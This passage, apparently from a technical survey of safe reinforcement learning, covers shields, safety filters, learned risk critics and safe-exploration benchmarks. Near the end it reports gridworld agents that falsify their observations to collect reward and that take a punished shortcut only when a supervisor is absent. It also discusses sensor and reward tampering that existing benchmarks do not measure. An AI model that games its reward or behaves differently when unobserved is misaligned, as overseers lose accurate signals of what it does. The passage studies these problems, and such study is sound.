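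In a second drone experiment, Könighofer and colleagues added wind that had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. They used a 20-step lookahead and tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them than the unshielded drone did. These two agents learned faster and earned higher rewards than either the unshielded agent or the agent with a threshold of 0.

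Pranger and Könighofer got similar results with an agent that had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so small risks can add up. If the muddy robot steps onto the polished floor and heads straight back, it has about a 1.1% chance of ending up on the carpet, counting every possible run of slides. The shield permits this trip every time. After 100 trips, the chance of at least one violation is about 67%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a shield could take past risks into account, but such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute.

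### Limiting the total risk

A designer would often prefer to limit the total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. But in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

The proof uses an example that amounts to a coin toss. After either heads or tails, the agent can choose a safe action or one that leads straight to disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action after only one of the two outcomes is within the limit, but a policy that takes it after both always ends in disaster. When the coin lands heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield permits the disastrous action after both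 outcomes, it lets an unsafe policy through, and if it blocks the action after either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore aim for shields that guarantee the limit and cannot permit any further policy without breaking it. In the coin example, one such shield permits the disastrous action only after heads. For larger problems, their algorithm starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's choices and adds each one if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the limit. An online version builds the log during training, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may permit it in later episodes. It must wait until an episode ends to change the shield, because changing it midway can let an unsafe policy pass.

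They tested the shields on several agents, including a simulated delivery drone trained without regard to safety. The results for this drone with a limit of 0.2 were:

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 21% |
| Limit on added risk at each step | 0.24 | 100% |
| Built online | 0.16 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.20 | 66% |

The limit on added risk at each step had no effect, since the drone's probability of reaching a bad state was also 0.24 without a shield. Both new shields kept to the total limit and permitted far more actions than the absolute shield. However, such a shield may need a large log before it permits many actions.

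Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the agent declare in advance how it will divide up its risk. The state includes a risk allowance q, which starts at the total limit p. With each action, the agent also assigns an allowance q(s′) to every possible next state, subject to

Σ T(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q,

and no allowance may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. Before the coin toss, for example, the agent could assign an allowance of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, which average 0.5. The shield then knows what the agent may do in the branch that does not happen. They proved that the total probability of reaching an unsafe state stays at or below p both during and after training.

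In experiments, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with CPO or a multiplier method. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially when it had to find a way around lava on the direct route.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The probabilistic shields so far assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities relevant to safety. These can be estimated from data, but if the robot happens not to slide in the first few trials, the estimated probability of sliding will be too low. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) allow for this error in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use a simulator to try every action in every state many times and count where each one leads. From the counts they compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. For example, if a robot never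 slides in 100 trials, the 95% interval for its probability of sliding runs from 0 to about 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a slide, the upper end is about 0.04%.

The shield then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits provably meets the required safety probability. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the intervals taken together. Under further conditions, there is also a bound on how much return the agent gives up, and this loss shrinks as more data narrow the intervals.

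A transition that never appears in the data may still be possible, however large the dataset. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability that every possible transition meets.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. Each transition distribution was sampled between 10 and 20,000 times, and the overall confidence level was 95%. The robust shields met the safety threshold wherever the algorithm could build them. With few samples, they were so restrictive that the agent earned less reward, and in one Pacman version the intervals were too wide to build a shield. With shields based on simple estimates, agents often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The sampling has to include dangerous actions, so it is best done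 in a simulator.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

An agent with limited sensors may not know which state it is in. Carr, Jansen and colleagues have the shield keep track of the belief support, which is the set of all states the agent could be in. If the current set is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and z is a possible observation in s′}.

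The shield permits an action only if every set of possible states that could result lies in the winning region. Suppose a robot does not know whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2. Going right is safe from cell 1 but not from cell 2, so the shield blocks it. Actions that gather information can help. In one task, the agent could scan its surroundings to narrow down the possibilities.

For absolute guarantees, the designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their exact probabilities. Carr, Jansen and colleagues found that, averaged over six tasks, unshielded agents violated the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe.

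They also tested whether an agent could learn to manage without its shield. When they switched the shield off suddenly partway through training, there were 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out, these numbers fell to 27 and 5. The agents had therefore learned much of the safe behaviour, but without the shield their safety was no longer guaranteed.

Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation because n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its borders, so that its shield can check whether leaving is safe. Their method could shield environments about a hundred times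 larger than earlier methods could handle.

### What the guarantee depends on

The model must include every transition that can really happen. Extra transitions only make an absolute shield more cautious, but a missing one can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if cell 2 were also slippery and the model omitted this, the shield could let a muddy robot stay there, and the robot could slide all the way to the carpet.

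In the mine example, the designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off, so no shield can satisfy both. Georgescu and colleagues' system detects such broken assumptions while the agent is running and computes a new shield from a repaired specification. It weakens the assumptions first and, if the rules can no longer all hold, weakens the rules too. The agent may then fully comply with a specification that is less strict than the original.

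The labels must also be correct. If nobody labels cell 1 as mud, the automaton never leaves its clean state and the shield permits every action. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. A shield would also let the agent in the tomato garden step into the bucket unless someone had written a formula forbidding it.

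Finally, the shield needs the true state, or a set of states that is sure to contain it. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user normally writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. For their own grid environments, the library generates a matching model automatically, which removes one source of error. The observations must still be accurate. If a muddy robot is in cell 2 but its location sensor reports cell 1, the shield will let it move right, whether the sensor is faulty or the robot has tampered with it.

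## How do safety layers, filters and learned critics correct actions?

Most shields choose from a short list of actions, such as left, right and stay. A robot arm or cooling system instead needs a number, such as a torque or fan speed, with too many possible values to list. Methods for these systems correct the proposed action. A safety layer changes it just enough to satisfy a constraint on the next state. A safety filter overrides any action that would take the system out of a set of states from which it can stay safe. Some filters use a learned critic, which estimates the risk of an action from experience, and hand control to a backup policy when the risk is too high.

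### The smallest correction

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer for physical systems whose sensors measure the quantities that matter for safety, such as temperatures and pressures in a data centre. These quantities are called safety signals. Signal i has the value c̄ᵢ(s) in state s, and the designer sets a limit Cᵢ that the signal must never exceed, even during training.

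The layer predicts the effect of an action a on each signal with a model that is linear in the action:

c̄ᵢ(s′) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa.

The action a is a list of numbers, and gᵢ(s) is a list of the same length that gives the effect of each number on the signal. The product gᵢ(s)ᵀa multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A small neural network, trained on logged transitions to minimize the squared prediction error, computes gᵢ(s) from the state.

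When the policy proposes an action μ, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every i.

If μ meets every constraint, it passes unchanged. Suppose instead that μ breaks exactly one constraint, and drop the index i. The Lagrangian for this single decision is

½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c̄ + gᵀa − C).

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg, so the correction runs along g, the direction that changes the signal fastest. The smallest sufficient correction leaves the signal exactly at its limit, which means c̄ + gᵀ(μ − λg) = C. Solving for λ gives

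λ = max(0, (c̄ + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg) and a* = μ − λg.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit, and the maximum with zero covers actions that were already safe.

For example, suppose a data centre is at 24°C and its limit is 25°C. The agent saves energy by cutting fan speed and water flow. A one-unit cut in fan speed raises the temperature by 1°C and a one-unit cut in water flow raises it by 2°C, so g = (1, 2). If the agent proposes to cut both by one unit, the predicted temperature is 27°C, which is 2°C over the limit. Since gᵀg = 5, λ is 2/5 = 0.4 and the corrected action is (0.6, 0.2), which raises the temperature by 1°C, to the limit. The layer reduces the cut in water flow by twice as much as the cut in fan speed because water flow has twice the effect on temperature.

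With several constraints, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time, which is plausible for a robot that has one nearest obstacle. Otherwise, the layer needs an iterative solver or a single model that combines the constraints.

The layer also checks only one step ahead, so the system must be able to react quickly and the limits need some slack. In one test task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer began correcting its velocity when the ball was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

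Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that follows a moving target and two with a spaceship that flies to a fixed one. They trained the layer's model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In ten runs of each task, agents with the layer never violated a constraint while learning. Agents that instead received a penalty for going near the walls violated the constraints at all six penalty-zone widths tested. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because each collision moved the ship to a new starting position.

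The count of zero violations leaves out the random episodes, which ended whenever the agent broke a constraint. The variety of the data from these episodes mattered more than the model's accuracy. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions improved but the safety layer performed worse.

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) still uses the projection formula, applying it to a learned Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target behaviour and must keep decreasing. When the constraint is not linear, the correction can be slow to compute for robots with many joints. *FAITH* (2026) instead trains a second network to output an approximate correction, so it is safe only to the extent that the learned networks are accurate.

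### Staying where safety can be kept

An action that looks harmless can make a later failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a robot moving at 3 metres per second that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 2 metres ahead.

Safety filters therefore keep the system in a safe set, a set of acceptable states that the system can always stay in, like a shield's winning region. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this set with a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it.

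A control barrier function is an h for which some available action always satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u is the action, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the set, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall any further. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the condition at the edge to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Extending the condition to the whole set has a practical benefit. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, a controller that satisfies the condition brings it back.

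Suppose a robot sets its own velocity directly, h is its distance from a wall, and α(h) = 0.5h. At 2 metres it may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 20 centimetres at up to 0.1. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, the filter substitutes 1, the nearest permitted speed. In many mechanical systems ḣ is linear in the action, so with one constraint and no limits on the action, the correction is the same projection as in the safety layer.

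For the robot with weak brakes, distance alone is not a valid h, because at high speed no available action satisfies the condition. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this, giving h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed towards it and the maximum braking is 1. But Wang and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding such functions, and that a valid one may describe a safe set much smaller than necessary.

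Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest safe set. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. In discrete time, if f(x, u) is the next state, the safety value is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and acts as safely as possible. The largest safe set contains every state where V(x) ≥ 0. For the braking robot, with l equal to the distance from the wall, V is again d − v²/2, the gap left after the robot brakes as hard as it can. Wang and colleagues compute the set for a car on a race track, and find that the set shrinks away from the track's edges as the car's speed rises.

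A reachability filter usually allows an action if V is at least zero in the next state, and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value. This interferes as little as possible, but if the policy keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, the system can jerk back and forth between the policy and the safety controller. A barrier-function filter gives smoother motion. For both filters, "unsafe" means outside a set of acceptable states that the designer wrote down, such as positions on the track and speeds within a range.

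### What a perfect filter costs

The closest safe action is not always the best one. If a pillar stands between a robot and its goal, the smallest correction might stop the robot in front of the pillar when it could have driven around. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter added after training has this weakness because it measures only the distance between actions and ignores their long-term effect on performance. The agent can instead learn with the filter in place. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Emam, Notomista and colleagues built the filter into the learning algorithm as a differentiable layer, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action affects the corrected one.

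*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training with a safety filter does not reduce final performance. The designer supplies a margin function g, and the failure set contains every state where g(s) < 0. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. A perfect filter φ(s, a) always outputs a safe action, and it leaves a unchanged if a is already safe.

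The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the environment stay fixed. It then has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves Ω*, whatever its learning algorithm proposes.
2. As with a fixed shield, learning algorithms still converge, provided that their usual requirements, such as enough exploration, hold with the filter in place.
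3. If a policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best achievable there, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The last part follows from comparing two maximisations. With the filter in place, the best value from state s is the maximum over all proposals a of

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)],

where r is the reward, V is now the best achievable return and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. Proposals can be anything, but the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so this equals the maximum over safe actions. Both problems therefore have the same equation for the best value, and that equation has only one solution. It does not matter which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, because the agent can always learn to propose the best safe action itself.

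The comparison is with policies that never fail, so an agent that accepts some risk of failure might still earn more reward. The filter has to stay on after training because the agent isn't trained to stop proposing unsafe actions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A car had to either reach a goal among four pillars or drive fast along a circle, while staying inside a square wall. Computing V on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car had at least 40 sensor readings, so they trained a network to estimate V, along with a fallback policy meant to keep the car safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate. Another simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely.

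In five runs of each task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than either CPO or a standard algorithm without a filter. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the others, and on the circle, those with the simulating filter learned faster and reached the highest final return. The violation counts cover only training on the task itself, not the 2 million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained in the simulator.

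The margin function, g, has to define failure in concrete terms. In the goal task, g was the shortest distance to a pillar or wall in the car's LiDAR readings, minus 2 centimetres, so a false reading would make the margin wrong.

### Learning risk from logged violations

The filters above need a model or simulator of the system and a precise description of failure. Both are hard to provide for a robot that sees only camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a log of past violations instead. Each state in the log has a label c, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A safety critic learns to predict future violations from these labels:

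Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

With a discount γ_risk of 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to a violation in three steps has a risk of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. When the risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. This second agent learns to choose actions with the lowest predicted risk, which leaves the task policy to maximize reward.

The log has to contain violations, so some must be caused first. For the navigation tasks, the experimenters placed the agent in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, the method performed well with 1,000 logged transitions but worse with fewer. It did much worse without early training on the log.

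When the recovery policy overrode the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the outcome under the action the task policy had proposed. This treats the override as part of the environment, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes that action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded in the block task. Könighofer and colleagues recommended the opposite labelling for shields.

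On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best of five earlier methods. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it did about three times as well. It has no formal guarantee, and violations still happened. In most tasks, they happened when the recovery policy was already in control, which suggests that the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not get out of it.

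Here, "unsafe" means labelled 1 in the log. A critic trained this way can generalise from one collision to another, but if every visit to the bucket in the tomato garden is labelled 0, it will learn that the bucket is safe.

### Comparing an action with a backup policy

A fixed risk threshold can be too strict in a state that is already dangerous. If every action there has a risk of at least 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, the agent can never act for itself. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead compare each action with what a backup policy μ would do. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes when

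Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

where Q̄ estimates the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state if the backup policy takes over after this action. With η = 0.05, SAILR lets through an action with risk 0.2 if the backup's own risk is 0.3, but it blocks one with risk 0.08 if the backup's risk is 0.01.

When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy steers the real system to safety. The learning algorithm receives different data, in which the episode ended at that point with a reward of −1. It therefore learns to avoid interventions, and the aim is a policy that is safe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues proved that the finished policy's discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, when it runs alone, is at most

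Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The first term is the backup policy's estimated risk from the start, σ allows for error in the risk estimate, and ε is the policy's shortfall from the best return in the modified task. The threshold η has to be very small for the bound to be useful, because with γ = 0.99, an η of 0.001 adds 0.1 to it. The policy may also earn less than the best safe policy, and the gap depends on how often SAILR would have interrupted that safe policy.

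In tests on a simulated point robot and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and multiplier methods. However, avoiding violations during training doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On the half-cheetah, a simple rule that predicted the height of one body part after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the experimenters removed the rule. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

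Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably failed because it blocked every action in some states. Their proof requires at least one permitted action wherever the rule can intervene. If a state has none, the agent may earn more by collecting reward on the way there and accepting the penalty at the end. The method also assumes that the designer knows every unsafe state, which for a walking robot might mean every state where it has fallen over.

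### Expanding from a safe starting point

SafeOpt (2015) tests only settings that it can already infer are safe, so it works without a backup policy. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), it was the first of a family of such algorithms and is designed to avoid all unsafe trials. It usually chooses settings for a whole trial, such as the parameters of a drone's flight controller, and the controller then chooses the individual actions.

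The inference comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting from results nearby and gives a confidence interval for the prediction. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified version to small drones with four rotors. It repeats these steps:

1. Find the settings whose performance is very likely to be above a minimum J_min, according to the confidence intervals. These form the safe set.
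2. Within this set, mark settings that might turn out to be the best, and settings whose results could add new members to the set.
3. Try the marked setting with the most uncertain result, and update the model.

Suppose the lowest safe score, J_min, is 0 and a setting of 1.0 scores 5. If the score can change by at most 10 per unit, every setting from 0.5 to 1.5 is safe. If 1.4 then scores 6, the safe range extends to 2.0. The original SafeOpt requires this limit to be known in advance, while the modified version relies on the confidence intervals alone.

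"Unsafe" here means a measured score below the minimum. Other versions have separate safety constraints, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) models each constraint with its own Gaussian process. The paper describes SafeOpt as also needing a set of settings known to be safe before it can start.

That starting set limits what SafeOpt can find. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set as everything that repeated expansion from the starting point would eventually classify as safe. For example, the drone might fly safely at settings up to 2.0, crash at those from 2.0 to 3.0, and perform best at 3.5. An algorithm that starts at 1.0 will not reach that best setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem by making stronger assumptions about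 the starting set, so the designer must know more about what is safe before learning begins.

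## What do the benchmarks count as a violation?

The standard benchmarks for safe exploration are sets of simulated tasks, mostly for robots, in which the simulator assigns a cost whenever the robot does something on a fixed list. The list covers physical violations such as hitting an obstacle, entering a marked area or moving too fast. None of the main benchmarks assigns a cost for interfering with sensors, the reward or the cost signal itself.

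### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released the Safety Gym benchmark suite in 2019 because researchers had been testing their methods on different tasks and comparing them in different ways. Its three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks are moving to a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 27 environments. The lowest level contains nothing unsafe, so only 18 environments test safety. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

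Five kinds of object can be unsafe:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, which the robot should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons are unsafe when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to keep clear of.

At each step the simulator returns the next observation, the reward, a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, and a combined cost. In the experiments, the combined cost was 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so two unsafe interactions on the same step still produced a combined cost of 1.

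The designer decides which objects count. In the goal task, hitting a vase is a violation at the hardest level but not at the middle level, even though the middle level also has one vase in the scene.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. The average return per episode shows how well the agent does its task, and the average total cost per episode shows whether it keeps to its budget. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so it includes harm from before the agent learned better. They set a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run could have 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the budget on average. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

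### What the first comparison found

The first experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore cost, and each also has a Lagrangian version that adds an adjustable penalty for cost. The fifth, CPO, is designed to keep every update within the cost budget. The results below are averages over the 18 environments, as a percentage of PPO's result. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the budget.

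| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. The Lagrangian methods did best by this rule, removing nearly all of the excess cost but losing between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept 78% of the return but also 59% of the excess cost. This contradicted the experiments Achiam and colleagues reported when they introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the failure predictor that gave the original CPO a margin of safety.

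Agents with low violation scores did not always behave usefully. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return at the middle difficulty level and 13% at the hardest. It earned no return with the Doggo robot, although PPO without constraints had taught the same robot to walk.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each average comes from only three training runs per environment, and Ray and colleagues warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and better settings might exist.

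### Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite. It added more robots, camera observations, tasks for several agents, and tasks in which a walking or swimming robot has to obey a speed limit. It also introduced a library of 16 algorithms and tested it on 54 environments. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost than PPO and 45% lower reward.

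Navigation was harder. On the most difficult goal task for Doggo, PPO earned a return of 42 with a cost of 123. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms had a cost of exactly zero, but each earned a return of no more than 0.09, so a robot that hardly moved would score about the same.

Researchers still use these tasks. Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and speed-limit tasks with a budget of zero, and Cheng and colleagues tested their smoothed Lagrangian on similar ones.

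Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made much larger experiments practical with *CRAX*, a newer suite that runs the simulation on a graphics processor. Their full evaluation took two weeks, and they estimate that an equivalent one on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each. In the main experiments, they ran every method ten times per task and level, for 500 million steps each time, and counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

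They compared eight methods. PPO ignores cost, and PPOCost subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate. PPOLag uses the ordinary multiplier, PPOPID uses the PID multiplier, and PPOSauté shows the agent its remaining budget. P3O increases a penalty when the policy is over budget. FOCOPS limits the size of each update, and CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost. In the table, a "win" is the highest reward among the safe policies on one task at one level.

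| Method | Wins (of 24) | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |

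No method was best on every task. PPOLag was the most reliably safe but often got little reward. On the hardest goal task its reward was 7, while P3O got 56 and was also safe. FOCOPS did well at navigation but barely learned some of the walking tasks. PPO, which ignores the safety constraint, did best on two tasks because the policy with the highest reward happened to satisfy the constraint.

The safety percentages depend on a sharp cut-off. On the easiest goal task, PPOLag counted as safe with a cost of 24.9 and P3O as unsafe with 25.2. PPOSauté's low score also depends on its penalty for going over budget, which was only 1 per step. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the penalty to 20 on that task, PPOSauté's cost fell from 94 to 12, but its reward fell from 35 to −11.

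The table describes policies at the end of training, but safe exploration also concerns behavior during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked costs during training for four of the methods at the easiest level. P3O, which had the most wins, went over budget the most. When a humanoid robot had to walk within a speed limit, P3O's average excess during training was larger than the budget itself. PPOLag and PPOPID also went over budget on this task, although all three methods finished within it.

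Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on each of the easiest tasks to see how many runs a fair comparison needs. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, which is a reason for caution about the older three-run results. Rewards depended much more on ordinary learning settings than on safety-specific ones. On the box-pushing task, for example, tightening PPO's limit on update size raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

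Learning to act safely from camera images remains largely unsolved. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods tested, including PPO without constraints, learned anything useful from 64-by-64-pixel images. On the other three, images lowered the reward and made it harder to stay within budget.

### What the cost functions measure

The cost functions in these three suites cover the following events.

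| What the cost measures | Example of a violation | Suites |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The robot hits a pillar or another solid obstacle | Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX |
| Dangerous area | The robot enters a hazard circle | Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX |
| Wrong target | The robot presses a button that is not the current goal | Safety Gym |
| Speed | The robot exceeds a speed limit | Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX |
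| Height | A humanoid rises above a limit that stands for a low ceiling | CRAX |
| Contact | A six-legged robot puts down a foot that it should keep raised | CRAX |
| Boundary | The robot leaves the permitted region | Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX |
| Joint angle | A finger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Interference with sensors, reward or cost | None | None |

Every cost depends on where the robot's body is, how it moves or what it touches. For example, CRAX charges for a hazard that the robot can pass through in proportion to

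max(0, 1 − d/r),

where d is the robot's distance from the centre of the hazard and r is the hazard's radius. The cost is highest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge. The simulator calculates d from the true positions, so the cost would be correct even if the robot's own sensors were wrong.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extended Safety Gym with more robots and eight kinds of constraint. They say these cover "the safety requirements encountered in real-world applications". But they distinguish constraints by how many objects there are, whether the robot can pass through them, whether they can move, and in what space, all of which describe physical obstacles. Ji and colleagues are more cautious about their own suite. They say it does not include every form of constraint, and give the safety of people who work alongside an AI system as an example of what is missing.

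The omission makes sense given the purpose of these suites. Their designers wanted to compare algorithms that receive a cost signal, so they chose harms that a simulator can measure exactly. As in other standard simulators, the robots also have no obvious way to tamper with their observations, reward or cost.

### A hidden score in the gridworlds

AI Safety Gridworlds, the suite that contains the tomato garden, can reveal tampering because it scores agents with a function they don't see. Leike and colleagues gave every environment a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the designer wants, including safety. They call a task a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ.

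*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the environments, and its figures for one of them show how far R and R* can diverge. In that environment, an agent has to get past a box to reach a goal. If it takes a detour and pushes the box sideways, it scores 43 on both functions. If it pushes the box straight down into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, it scores 45 on R and 35 on R*.

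Safe exploration is one of the robustness problems, and its only environment is the island surrounded by water. The tomato garden, listed under reward gaming, is a specification problem. So is the absent supervisor, in which an agent can take a shortcut to its goal. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell when. The shortcut incurs a 30-point punishment only if the supervisor is present, but R* subtracts the 30 points either way. The agent exploits a gap in the reward channel that it did not create, without corrupting anything.

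Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

| Environment | Type of problem | Extra information | What both algorithms learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | Specification | None | To falsify their observations instead of watering |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | Whether the supervisor is present | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is absent |
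| Island navigation | Robustness | Distance to the nearest water | To reach the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

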